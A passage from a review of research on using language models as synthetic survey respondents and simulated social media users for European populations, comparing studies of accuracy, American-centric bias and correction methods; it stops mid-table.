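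Bulgarians were the hardest to simulate. Geng and colleagues guess that the models were trained on less text about Bulgaria, in which case the errors would reflect a lack of knowledge about the country. They studied only four countries, so they couldn't check whether errors grow as the amount of text shrinks.

### A Czech election the models already knew

Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, got much better results for the 2021 Czech parliamentary election. They described 3,880 survey participants in Czech to four OpenAI models. One participant was a 43-year-old man without a school-leaving certificate who lived in a village in the Beroun district, worked full-time and had little interest in politics. The description ended with "I voted for:".

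Instead of a single party, the models had to give a probability of voting at all and a probability for each party. A person's contribution to a party's result was

weight = P(votes) × P(party | votes)

If the model predicts that a man has an 80% chance of voting and a 50% chance of choosing the party ANO if he votes, he adds 0.4 votes to ANO's total. Each party's simulated vote share is its total divided by the total for all parties. This method keeps the model's uncertainty, which would be lost if the model had to pick one answer for each person.

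The best models' simulated vote shares were off by about 2.5 percentage points on average, an error similar to that of the last polls before the election. But that average covers nine categories, and several of these are parties with only a few percent of the vote, for which a large error is hardly possible.

The models also reproduced the relations between parties. In GPT-4o's results, the kinds of people who leaned towards the centre-right coalition SPOLU also leaned towards the Pirates and Mayors (a correlation of 0.76), and those who leaned towards ANO also leaned towards the far-right SPD (0.65). Those more likely to support ANO were less likely to support the Pirates and Mayors (−0.81). Real results from Czech municipalities show the same two camps, which suggests that the division isn't just an American view of Czech politics.

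All four models were trained on text written after the election. When Neruda and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for the result, its answer was off by 0.5 points, a fifth of the simulation's error. The models' training data probably also included many articles about who votes for ANO. Neruda and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their method as a way to explore what models have learned, not to forecast. They also call elections an easy case, because people write so much about them.

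This may explain much of the contrast with the European Parliament study, in which predictions for Slavic-speaking countries were poor. The models in the Czech study had to reconstruct a past election, while GPT-4 Turbo had to predict a future one. A fairer Czech test would use the October 2025 election, which was held after all four models' training cutoffs.

### Newer models in 27 countries

In their Eurobarometer study, D'Ecclesiis and colleagues used newer models and a topic that newspapers cover less than elections. The 2024 Eurobarometer survey asked people in all 27 EU countries about artificial intelligence (AI) at work. The researchers kept participants aged 18 to 65 who weren't retired, which left between 10,935 and 12,583 people, depending on the questions.

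Besides the usual characteristics, the descriptions covered people's workplaces, life satisfaction, trust in institutions and contact with AI at work. The four models were Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-4.1 mini. Their developers have since replaced all four. For comparison, D'Ecclesiis and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard statistical method, on the real answers of other participants.

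The table shows the results for general attitudes to AI, averaged over five questions. In the first and third columns, 1 is a perfect correlation. In the other two, 1 means the right amount of variation, below 1 means too little, and above 1 means too much.

| | Individual answers | Spread of answers | Country averages | Differences between education groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 1.06 |
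| GPT | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 1.80 |
| Gemini | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Grok | 0.37 | 1.33 | 0.58 | 3.36 |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.48 | | 0.90 |

(The random forest has no figure for country averages because it was given them.)

No model was best at everything. Of the language models, Claude came closest on individuals and education groups, but its answers varied too little. GPT's answers had the most realistic spread, but it ranked countries least accurately. Grok's answers varied too much, and it made the gap between education groups more than three times too large. The random forest predicted individuals best, but its answers varied even less than Claude's, so the problem of too little variation isn't limited to language models.

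The models did worse on specific uses of AI, such as hiring, monitoring and automated dismissal. All four underestimated how favourable Europeans were to these uses, by 0.26 to 0.69 points on a four-point scale. GPT and Grok also failed to reproduce most of the differences between countries, with correlations of 0.19.

This error could reflect American attitudes if Americans are warier of AI at work than Europeans are. But developers may instead have trained the models to sound cautious about AI, which would affect simulated Americans just as much. The Eurobarometer doesn't survey Americans, so it can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

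### Right about countries, wrong about people

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to find out where a synthetic sample's accuracy comes from. ("Silicon sampling" is another name for using synthetic respondents.) Wang took 685 participants from each of the 30 countries in a recent round of the European Social Survey and simulated their answers to 42 questions about subjects such as trust, immigration, health and happiness.

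The full description had 20 characteristics. Wang added or removed them in groups and measured how the results changed. For each question, the main measure was the correlation between the 30 simulated country averages and the real ones. The table gives the median over the 42 questions for Qwen 2.5 7B, the better of the two models.

| What the model was told | Correlation of country averages |
|---|---|
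| Gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| Gender, age, birth year and country | 0.52 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| All 20 characteristics | 0.44 |
| No model: average of neighbouring countries | 0.55 |

Nearly all of the accuracy came from giving the model the country's name. Adding information about a person's income, education and politics made the results slightly worse.

Wang also gave every participant a false country in the prompt. On questions where a higher number means more of what the question asks about, the correlation with their real country fell to 0.34, compared with 0.40 when the prompt named no country and 0.56 when it named the right one. So the model used the name, but the results matched the named country hardly any better than the real one. The rest of the description still contained clues to where the person lived.

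### Countries in reverse order

On 11 of the 42 questions, the model ranked the countries backwards. The correlation was worst, at −0.82, on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. A tester could easily mistake this for a serious gap in the model's knowledge of the countries.

The cause was the answer scale. In the survey, 1 on this question means "agree strongly" and 5 means "disagree strongly", but Wang's prompts for most questions gave only the range of numbers. A model that predicts tolerant answers from Swedes but treats high numbers as agreement would give them a 4, which counts as intolerant in the survey.

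Wang tested this explanation by naming the two ends of the scale in words for 22 questions. Adding the country's name had made the ranking worse on questions with a reversed scale when the scale had only numbers. Once the ends were named, adding the country improved the ranking on 8 of the 10 reversed questions in the main comparison. The second model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the same effect.

This error has nothing to do with America or any other country. Anyone who tests synthetic respondents should write out what the numbers mean and check each question separately, because an overall score can hide the problem. When Wang pooled all the questions and countries in one calculation, the correlation was 0.82, mainly because some questions had scales up to 10 and others only up to 4.

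### Why the average can be right and the people wrong

Within each country, the model barely predicted how people's answers differed. The median correlation between a person's simulated and real answers was at most 0.03. A simple regression on five demographic characteristics reached 0.21, so the descriptions contained some usable information, although the regression had the advantage of being fitted to the real answers. Naming the ends of the scale raised the model's correlation on the 22 questions from 0.01 to 0.08. Wang ran the same prompts twice and found that 95% of the variation among simulated people from one country was random.

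An invented example shows how this can produce a decent ranking of countries. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, Finns trust the police at 8 on average and Bulgarians at 4. The model associates Finland with trust, so it gives each Finn a 7 and each Bulgarian a 6, plus or minus a random amount that varies from person to person. Across hundreds of people, the random amounts cancel out, and Finland correctly comes out ahead. But the gap is one point instead of four, and the model can't predict which Finns distrust the police.

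Even the models' averages are right only in their order. In Wang's results, they were off by 18% of the scale, while the average of a country's neighbours was off by less than 6% and was closer on 41 of the 42 questions. A researcher who has survey data from Norway and Sweden would estimate Danish answers better by averaging that data than by asking one of these models.

Wang uses the term "country-level assumption" for what the model associates with a country's name. This may be real knowledge from reports about surveys, or a national stereotype that happens to be partly true. The results fit both explanations. The model did best on trust in the police, parliament and courts, which journalists often compare between countries.

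Wang's models failed almost completely at predicting individuals, but better models may not. The two models were small and already old, and the prompts were all in English and named no parties. In the Eurobarometer study, simulated and real individual answers correlated at up to 0.40, but that figure isn't directly comparable. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues averaged several questions, which removes noise, and their descriptions of respondents included closely related attitudes. They also calculated the correlation across all 27 countries at once, so predicting differences between countries, such as Finland and Bulgaria, raised the score. Repeating their calculation within each country would show how well the newer models predict differences between individuals.

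### Adding Americans to the test

None of these European surveys includes Americans, so the studies based on them can't show whether simulated Europeans answer too much like Americans. But *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (2024) simulated both American and German voters. It found that in both countries, simulations were less accurate for opinions on issues than for votes. However, comparing accuracy only shows where a model does worse, not whether its mistakes make simulated Germans answer more like Americans.

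Checking this requires questions that people in both countries have answered, such as those in the World Values Survey. For each question, a tester could calculate two numbers:

error = simulated Danes − real Danes

gap = real Americans − real Danes

If 60% of Danes, 40% of Americans and 50% of the simulated Danes agree with a statement, the error is half the gap, so the model has moved the Danes halfway towards the Americans. Over many questions, a regression can estimate how far it moves them on average:

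error = a + b × gap + c × (international average − real Danes)

If b is close to 1, the simulated Danes answer like Americans, and if it is close to 0, American opinion doesn't explain the errors. The last term separates a bias towards American answers from flattening towards the international average. The constant a accounts for a general tendency to agree too often.

The tester should also simulate Americans, using the same questions and the same kind of description. If the simulated Americans vary as little as the simulated Danes, and the model is just as bad at telling one American from another, those faults come from simulating people with a language model, and better knowledge of Denmark won't fix them.

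## Simulating European social media users

A survey can measure what Danes think, but not how Danish debate would change if a platform ranked posts differently. Outside researchers can rarely test this on a real platform, and some changes might harm its users. So they build artificial social networks in which language models play the users, and change the ranking there.

To simulate a user, a model usually receives a profile, past posts or both. The profile describes the person, much as it would in a survey simulation, and the posts show how the person writes and argues. The model then replies to a new message as that person. For example, it might receive a short profile of Mette, the invented warehouse worker, and 30 of her old comments, then write her reply to a politician's post about early retirement. In a full simulation, other simulated users read her reply and respond.

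### The TWON project

The main European project of this kind is TWON, short for "TWin of Online Social Networks", which the EU funded from April 2023 to March 2026 (Pfannschmidt and Fegert, 2025, *Policy Handouts*). It aimed to build digital twins of social networks and use them to study how debate would have gone on a platform with a different design, according to *A deeper understanding of online social platforms* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The two planned case studies were the war in Ukraine and COVID-19.

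According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the project in its first year built a social network site where people and bots could interact, and began work on a generator of artificial networks and on simulated users with different political leanings. *Agent-Based Simulations of Online Political Discussions* (2025) combines similar parts to simulate discussions about German elections. One version of a small Llama model writes posts in the style of members of parliament, given some topics and an ideology, and another writes replies, given a post and an ideology. A database stores the conversation, and a ranking service orders it.

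The project's organisers plan to offer its simulation tools to policymakers and civil society groups, according to KIT's *TWON Final Event and 4th CitizenLab in Brussels* (2026). Mistakes in simulating European users could then affect policy.

### A social network as a loop

Simon Münker, Nils Schwager and Achim Rettinger, who worked on TWON, give a formal description of such a network in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*. In simplified form, each round has three steps for every user:

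messages seen = r(messages sent by others)

new state = u(old state, messages seen)

next messages = b(new state)

The function r stands for the platform, which can filter and rank messages, attach warnings or insert advertisements. A user's state is the record of all messages the user has sent and received, and the function u adds the latest ones. The function b stands for the user's behaviour, which a language model imitates.

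Researchers test how realistic the simulation is by comparing the messages b predicts with those the real user wrote, and the feed r predicts with the one the user saw. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger argue that anyone who reports a finding from a simulation, such as less hate speech under a new ranking, should also report the errors in both predictions. Their own experiments test only b, and only on single messages, so they don't show whether a whole simulated debate would be realistic.

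### American and German users on X

These experiments used posts from X about American and German politics from the first half of 2023. The English data had 930,000 posts by members of the national parliament and 17.8 million replies from ordinary users. The German data had 155,000 posts and 185,000 replies. After reposts, very short texts and anything with a link were removed, only the most active users were kept.

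Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, wrote a politician's post from a topic, a name and a party, and an ordinary user's reply from an incoming post and examples of that user's earlier replies. The researchers tested the model with the prompt alone, and then, still using the prompt, after fine-tuning it on real posts or replies.

They measured the overlap with the real text in several ways. One was BLEU, a standard score from machine translation that combines matches between word sequences of different lengths. If a user wrote "the government should lower taxes now" and the model wrote "the government should raise taxes now", five of the six words and three of the five pairs of neighbouring words would match, although the sentences demand opposite things. The researchers therefore also used a second model to measure how far apart the two texts were in meaning.

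The table shows the prompted model's value before each arrow and the fine-tuned model's value after it. Higher is better in the first two rows, 1 is ideal for length, and lower is better for distance.

| | English posts | German posts | English replies | German replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.015 → 0.085 | 0.009 → 0.025 | 0.019 → 0.239 | 0.005 → 0.021 |
| Matching words | 0.157 → 0.294 | 0.176 → 0.238 | 0.167 → 0.387 | 0.099 → 0.148 |
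| Length relative to the real text | 1.63 → 1.00 | 1.14 → 1.02 | 1.32 → 0.92 | 1.96 → 0.79 |
| Distance in meaning | 2.02 → 1.46 | 2.53 → 1.50 | 2.01 → 1.43 | 3.86 → 2.89 |

The English models did better on all measures for replies but not for posts, although Münker, Schwager and Rettinger conclude that they did so for both. For posts, the prompted model matched more words and came closer to the right length in German than in English. After fine-tuning, German posts were almost as close in meaning as English ones.

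A separate model predicted whether a user would reply to a post. It was right 97% of the time in English and about 71% in German; guessing would be right 50% of the time. But the researchers counted every post a user didn't reply to as one the user had decided to ignore, and many users probably never saw those posts.

### Is German the problem?

The English data had 96 times as many replies as the German data, so the gap might come from the amount of fine-tuning data. It might also come from the model's weaker German, or German users might be harder to predict.

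Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) removed one of these differences in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* by using the same number of users in each language, 3,800 for training and 650 for testing. They used three larger models and added Luxembourgish, with comments from the broadcaster RTL's website. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with distances on a different scale from those above.

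| | English | German | Luxembourgish |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.053 → 0.083 | 0.065 → 0.095 | 0.007 → 0.009 |
| Distance in meaning | 0.420 → 0.397 | 0.509 → 0.504 | 0.579 → 0.605 |

The German replies now scored slightly higher on BLEU than the English ones, whereas in the earlier study they had scored less than a tenth as much. The studies differ in other ways too, but this result makes it doubtful that the model's German was the main cause of the earlier gap. The difference in meaning remained. Fine-tuning brought the English replies closer to what users had meant, hardly changed the German ones and made the Luxembourgish ones worse, even though their length improved. A simulated Luxembourger can therefore look more authentic after fine-tuning but express less of what the real person thinks.

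Schwager and colleagues also compared profiles with past replies, in English. A prompted model given only a profile wrote replies almost five times too long, with a distance of 0.513. Given past replies instead, it wrote replies of about the right length, with a distance of 0.428. A fine-tuned model given no information about the user reached 0.418, and adding both the profile and the past replies lowered this only to 0.397. So most of the improvement came from learning how people on X reply in general. The rest came from learning what distinguishes one user from another, which a simulation of voters of different Danish parties needs to capture.

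None of these measures can identify American-centrism, so the weaker German results are compatible with American assumptions but aren't evidence of them.

### Real and generated replies

The related *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (Münker, Schwager and colleagues, 2026) compares real replies with ones generated by Qwen3 8B, which was given three earlier exchanges by a user and a fourth post to answer. For each of 1,000 English and 1,000 German cases, the dataset contains the user's real reply, one from the prompted model and one from a version fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. It leaves out the most active users, whereas the earlier study kept only those.

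The prompted replies used conjunctions differently from real replies, which suggests their sentences were more complex. They also covered a wider range of topics and expressed positive emotions more often. Münker and colleagues suggest that models tend towards "ideal" communication and fail to reproduce the errors and inconsistencies of real users.

They then trained software to sort the replies into real, prompted and fine-tuned ones, instead of asking human readers to do it. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of each type's replies that the software found with how often it was right when it named that type. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing among three equally common types gives about 0.33.

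| | Real | Fine-tuned | Prompted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| English | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

For prompted German replies, a simple method based on word frequencies did just as well on its own (0.83), so the vocabulary must differ noticeably. The published results don't show which words the method relied on. If they included American institutions or issues, that would be direct evidence of American-centrism, and a tester could extract the words from the public dataset fairly easily.

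Münker and colleagues also compared the average features of each group of replies. On a measure of how replies cluster by meaning, fine-tuning raised the similarity to real replies from 0.80 to 0.97 in German and from 0.90 to 0.96 in English. They advise against comparing the two languages directly because the datasets differ in context and type of discussion. The same caution should apply to the gap between English and German in the earlier study, which also used political posts on X from early 2023.

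### When agents speak different languages

All these experiments stop after one reply. *Multilingual Agent-Based World Modeling for Social Science* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates users from several countries who write to one another in their own languages. Their profiles come from the World Values Survey. In each of 20 rounds, a user reads up to five recommended posts, translated into the user's language by Google Translate, then writes a post and answers a survey question. The recommender favours recent posts similar in meaning to the user's own.

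Before connecting the countries, the researchers compared simulations in English and in the local language, using a question about whether foreign trade raises or lowers wages. The local language brought the answers closer to the real survey in 13 of 21 countries. If language made no difference, a result of 13 or more would still occur about one time in five, so the count alone is weak evidence. The size of the differences is stronger evidence. Using the local language reduced the error by up to 0.18, on a scale with a maximum of about 0.82, and Ukrainian was among the languages with the largest gains. English was more accurate almost only in Spanish-speaking countries, and by smaller margins.

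This result gives some support to simulating Danes in Danish, but it covers only one question. It also doesn't show that the English-speaking agents gave American answers, because the error measures only how far their answers were from local opinion.

Contact between countries then changed some opinions. Simulated South Koreans became clearly more positive about trade after reading posts by Brazilians and Peruvians, which made up 73% of their recommendations in the first round. By round 8 that share had fallen to 3.5%, and the Koreans were mostly reading one another's posts. Simulated Americans hardly changed their views in a separate run with Indians and Japanese.

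The only western European country in these conversations was the Netherlands. Zhang and colleagues tested whether Dutch views on family decisions about marriage would spread to Zimbabwe. Fifty Dutch users had little effect, because their posts made up less than 2% of what Zimbabweans saw. Five Dutch news organisations had more effect, but the simulation guaranteed every user at least one news post per round. Both results therefore depend heavily on the design of the feed.

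Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to reach agreement faster than people do, and the researchers had no record of real opinions changing over a comparable period. Their simulation can show that agents influence one another across languages, but not how quickly Europeans would do so.

### Caricatures of Americans

If American-centrism were the main reason simulated Europeans are unrealistic, simulated Americans should be much more realistic. Early results looked promising. In *Agent-Based Modelling Meets Generative AI in Social Network Simulations* (2024), at least 86% of agents kept the political leaning of the real users they imitated in the 2020 American election.

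A simulated user can keep a real person's political leaning and still misrepresent it. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo et al., 2025) used six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families to imitate 1,186 real users who had discussed the 2024 American election on X. Each model replied to the same posts as the real user, once given only the user's political leaning and once given the user's biography and 30 earlier posts.

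The additional information made the agents more partisan. When DeepSeek imitated Republicans, the share of Republican replies rose from about 45% to 95%. When it imitated neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. Most of the other models also portrayed neutral users as partisans, although the larger Gemini model still gave a sizeable share of neutral replies.

The models also exaggerated the users' style. Only about 13% of the human posts contained an emoji and 4% a hashtag, while Mistral used them in over 49% of its replies. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real users did, and hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10 to 15 times as often. An automatic classifier rated about 5% of the human replies as toxic. Gemini exceeded this rate when it was given the user's earlier posts, but all the models had low rates when they were given only the user's political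 leaning. The models caricatured users on both sides, but right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones.

Nudo and colleagues call this "generative exaggeration". Their classifiers may be biased, and they chose only political posts as examples, which probably encouraged political replies. Even so, a lack of text about Trump and Harris is very unlikely to explain the models' failure. Models can therefore simulate users unrealistically even when the topic is American politics, so an unrealistic simulated Dane is not in itself evidence of American-centrism.

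Simulated Europeans can be unrealistic in a different way, by varying less in tone and toxicity than real users. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2026) found this with agents whose activity and political leanings came from Twitter conversations around the 2022 Italian election. The agents did write coherent posts and form a realistic network. The Italian and American studies used different methods, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to the country.

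A model's tendency to exaggerate political views could also combine with its American-centrism. A simulated supporter of the Danish People's Party might demand gun rights and lower taxes if the model draws on an American idea of what right-wing people care about, or talk only about immigration if it draws on a Danish one. Both would be caricatures. A tester could distinguish these cases by having the same model imitate Danes and Americans with the same kind of prompt, then checking which topics and symbols it overuses for each.

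### How a wrong assumption could spread

Suppose a simulated Dane writes that she can't leave her job because she would lose her health insurance. A test of single replies would count this as one mistake, but in a simulated network other agents also read it. One of them may answer that his family has the same problem, since a language model tends to continue from the assumptions in its prompt. The post also stays in the first agent's history, so a model instructed to stay consistent may repeat the mistake. A recommender that favours similar posts would then show more posts on the topic to the agents who have already joined in.

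Real Danes would probably correct her, but simulated Danes might not, because they usually all run on the same model and may share the same wrong assumption.

This is reasoning, not a measured effect. Zhang and colleagues showed that opinions can spread between agents, but no published study seems to have followed an American assumption through a simulated European network. A simple calculation shows why it would be worth measuring. Let p be the chance that a post contains the mistake when its author hasn't seen it, q the chance after the author has seen it at least once, and s the share of posts with the mistake in the current round. If everyone reads five random posts per round, then

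next s = q − (q − p) × (1 − s)⁵

With invented values of 5% for p and 30% for q, the share rises from 5% to 11% in the second round and 16% in the third, and levels off at about 23%. A test of single replies would find the 5% but miss the later increase. The size of that increase depends on how strongly agents respond to one another's mistakes. If seeing the mistake raises the chance of repeating it only to 6%, the share stays close to 5%.

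To measure this, a tester could run the same Danish simulation many times, adding a post that assumes job-based health insurance to half the runs and a harmless post of the same length to the other half. Danish readers would then count the later posts that accept the assumption rather than correct it. A third set of runs could add a false assumption that fits no country. If that assumption spread just as far, it would mean the agents accept false assumptions in general and are not especially receptive to American ones.

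### False findings and fake accounts

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess their effects on civic discourse, and Münker, Schwager and Rettinger see simulation as a way to get the evidence. Unrealistic simulated users could make that evidence misleading. If simulated Danes split into two hostile camps, a feed that mixes them might look effective, although it would do little in a country with about a dozen parties. If the simulated users are too polite, a feed that spreads insults could appear safe. A regulator might then impose a useless rule or overlook a real harm, and the public would get a false picture of how Danes or Germans argue.

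More realistic agents also carry a risk, because people could use them to run fake accounts. Schwager and colleagues warn of coordinated campaigns that seem to come from many different users, disinformation aimed at particular groups, and the impersonation of real people. Correcting American-centrism could add to this risk, because it would remove American assumptions that might make a Dane suspicious of a supposedly Danish account.

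The people whose posts trained these models also never explicitly consented to being imitated. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger therefore published neither their data nor their models of individual users, and they accept that this makes their results harder to check. Other TWON researchers have published real replies, including 2,000 in the reply-prediction dataset and German replies from Twitter in the project's public data release (TWON, 2025).

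## Correcting the American default

Corrections range in effort from adding a few words to the prompt to training a separate model for a country, which can take thousands of hours on specialised processors.

### Naming the country

Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin (2024), in *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model*, measured how much telling a model where a person lives helps it simulate that person. They repeated an experiment in which people in 14 European countries and Israel had read a news article predicting economic trouble. Some versions of the article blamed politicians, immigrants or both. Participants rated how much the article had persuaded them and how willing they were to act on it. Kwok and colleagues described all 7,286 participants to GPT-3.5, which answered in their place.

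For each country, the researchers checked whether real and simulated people differed from the international average in the same direction. Guessing would be right half the time. The directions agreed in 51% of cases when the prompt left out the country and in 70% when it named it.

This measure does not reflect the size of the differences, which GPT-3.5 badly understated. On a seven-point scale, the article persuaded real Greeks 1.11 points more than average and simulated Greeks only 0.22 points more. It persuaded real Swedes 0.78 points less than average and simulated Swedes only 0.04 points less.

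GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but naming the country is still the obvious first step. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research that also found that generic prompts produce Western value profiles and that naming a culture can bring the answers closer to it. This method fails when the model lacks the relevant fact, and LocQA found American answers among the errors even when the country was named.

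### Writing in the local language

Kwok and colleagues also translated the prompts into each country's main language, while still naming the country. Agreement on the differences between countries fell to no better than chance, as it did when they gave each country a randomly chosen language. But when they assigned languages at random to individuals, so that each country's simulated people used a mixture, agreement stayed about as high as with English for everyone.

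A likely explanation is that each language pushes GPT-3.5's ratings up or down in its own way. If all simulated Greeks answer in Greek, the effect of the language looks like a Greek opinion. Anyone comparing simulated countries should therefore also run the comparison in a single language.

The evidence for using the local language on factual questions is stronger for newer models. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang and colleagues found that four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered most questions about local culture better in the local language than in English. Across all models, the local language had a clear advantage only in Chinese and French. Every version of these questions named the country, so the test doesn't show the effect of language alone.

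The evidence on values is less encouraging. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared American and Chinese models and found that changing the language generally made no significant difference to their values. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that language changed models' moral judgements, but the changes only partly matched human cultural patterns. But Danish and Dutch answers fitted local opinion fairly well in the test by Rystrøm and colleagues, so a tester has to check each language separately.

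### An average person from France

Even when the prompt names a country, a model can give answers closer to American values than to local ones. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Mistral Large, a 24-question survey from Geert Hofstede, the Dutch social psychologist who described national cultures by their scores on six dimensions. They told each model to answer as an average person, either from one of six countries or with no country specified.

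Four questions determine each score. For uncertainty avoidance, the formula is

score = 40 × (m18 − m15) + 25 × (m21 − m24) + C

where m18 is the average answer to question 18, and so on. The constant C moves all the scores on a dimension up or down together. To compare a model with a country, Luther and Brown took the difference between their scores on each dimension, ignored the sign, and added up the six differences. A distance of 0 would be a perfect match.

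The table shows GPT-5's scores as a French person next to Hofstede's scores for the two countries.

| Dimension | A high score means | GPT-5 as French | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | People accept unequal power | 56.7 | 68 | 40 |
| Individualism | People put themselves before the group | 92.4 | 71 | 91 |
| Masculinity | People value competition over care | 29.4 | 43 | 62 |
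| Uncertainty avoidance | People dislike ambiguity | 39.2 | 86 | 46 |
| Long-term orientation | People value thrift and persistence | 30.6 | 63.5 | 25.7 |
| Indulgence | People feel free to enjoy life | 80.4 | 47.8 | 68.1 |

GPT-5 is about 47 points from France and 7 from the United States on uncertainty avoidance. It is closer to France than to the United States on power distance and masculinity. Its distance over all six dimensions is 158.61 from France and 74.73 from the United States, which a general Western bias wouldn't explain.

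All eight models were closer to the United States than to France when they answered as French people. Luther and Brown write that the French prompt also shifted every model towards the United States, but by their own figures it moved three models away from the United States and five away from France. GPT-5 moved closer to both countries. With no country in the prompt, its distance was 87.13 from the United States and 205.31 from France. After the prompt named France, it was still much closer to the United States.

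These distances are only a rough guide. The constants put the midpoint between the highest and lowest score on each dimension at 50, so adding one model with extreme answers could change every distance. Hofstede's scores for the first four dimensions also come from surveys of IBM employees around 1970, and French people may have changed since then. When the prompt named no country, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 came out closest to Iran, which seems unlikely to describe their values accurately.

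### From an American default to a stereotype

A prompt that names a nationality can also make a simulated person too stereotypical. If the prompt stresses that Mette, the invented warehouse worker, is Danish, the model may stop giving her worries about health insurance, but it may also have her cycle everywhere, praise high taxes and mention "hygge" in every post. Her posts would contain no American assumptions, but few Danes write like that.

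A tester can look for such exaggeration by comparing the simulated difference between two countries with the real one:

ratio = (simulated French − simulated Americans) / (real French − real Americans)

A ratio of 1 is ideal. Above 1, the model exaggerates the difference, and between 0 and 1 it understates it. A negative ratio means that the difference goes the wrong way. This calculation also avoids the problem with Luther and Brown's constants, which cancel out in the subtraction. Their scores for GPT-5 give these results:

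| Dimension | Real difference | GPT-5's difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculinity | −19.0 | −38.5 | 2.0 |
| Power distance | +28.0 | +46.7 | 1.7 |
| Indulgence | −20.3 | −11.2 | 0.6 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | +40.0 | +6.5 | 0.2 |
| Long-term orientation | +37.8 | −2.4 | −0.1 |
| Individualism | −20.0 | +4.2 | −0.2 |

Luther and Brown suggest that GPT-5 overcorrected when they named a country. For France, it did so on only two dimensions, masculinity and power distance, where it made the French differ from Americans roughly twice as much as they do in Hofstede's scores. It showed almost none of the largest difference, which is in uncertainty avoidance. A stronger instruction to be French might therefore fix the error on uncertainty avoidance but worsen the other two. The exaggeration doesn't prove that GPT-5 is stereotyping, because one or two questions account for most of the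 variation on each dimension.

A model can also treat a majority view as if the whole country held it, by giving every simulated Dane the same answer. The risk is greatest when the model answers mainly from what it associates with the country, as Wang's synthetic respondents did. A tester could look for such generalisations in text using a label from Pawar and colleagues, who mark where a response applies a claim about a whole group to individuals.

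Stating the relevant circumstances in the prompt may be safer than stressing the nationality. Adding "Everyone who lives here has tax-funded health care, whether or not they have a job" corrects Mette's mistake without telling the model to play a typical Dane. This works only for mistakes that someone has anticipated, and a tester would still need to compare it with a prompt that just names Denmark.

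### Training on survey answers

Activation steering changes a model's internal activity without further training. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) found, however, that pushing a model along one cultural dimension also moves it along another. Fine-tuning on survey results changes the model itself and gives it a separate target for each question and country.

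*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training models on results from the World Values Survey. One prompt asks how someone from Andorra would describe their interest in politics, with four lettered options. The model gives each letter a probability of being the first token of its answer. Training adjusts the model to bring these probabilities closer to the shares of Andorran respondents who chose each option: 15% very interested, 29% somewhat, 28% not very and 28% not at all.

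The training minimises a standard measure of mismatch:

loss = sum over the options of: real share × ln(real share / model's probability)

Suppose 80% of Danes answer yes to a question and 20% answer no. If the model gives each option 50%, the loss is 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5), or about 0.19. If it moves to 70% yes and 30% no, the loss falls to about 0.03.

Cao and colleagues trained seven models on data from 46 countries, then tested them on new questions and on other countries, including Czechia and Greece. They also repeated the tests with a randomly chosen wrong country in each prompt. The table shows how similar the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B's answers were to the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

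| | Right country named | Wrong country named |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.613 | 0.599 |
| After training | 0.823 | 0.786 |

Over four fifths of the improvement remained when the prompt named the wrong country. The model seems to have learned mostly how people everywhere answer such questions. But it also became somewhat more sensitive to the country, since the gain from naming the right one rose from 0.014 before training to 0.037 afterwards.

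Training helped most with questions the model had already seen. The similarity between its answers and real answers in new countries was 0.88 to 0.89 for these questions and about 0.78 for new ones. Its answers still varied less between countries than real answers do. The training covers only choosing an answer option, so Cao and colleagues don't claim that it would make a chatbot less biased. For the same reason, a researcher who wants a model to write posts as Mette would need another method.

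### Starting from a real national figure

Giving a model the real Danish result is one way to prevent it from replacing Danish opinion with American opinion. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026), the model starts from the national answer to a question and estimates how a particular group differs from it. For example, if 60% of Danes support a policy, it might estimate that support among people under 30 is five points higher.

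Imam fine-tuned an open-weight model on more than 12 million published group results from about 40 European countries. He founded Bineric AI, the Oslo company that sells the system through its Simulayer platform. He has not released the model or named his data sources, so nobody else can reproduce the results exactly.

For comparison, Imam built a simple statistical model. It starts with the new national figure and adds the group's usual difference from the national figure on earlier questions with the same answer format. He also gave Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 the same input as his own model and a few solved examples. Error in the table is the percentage of answers that would have to move to another option to match the real result.

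| Test | Imam's model | Statistical model | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
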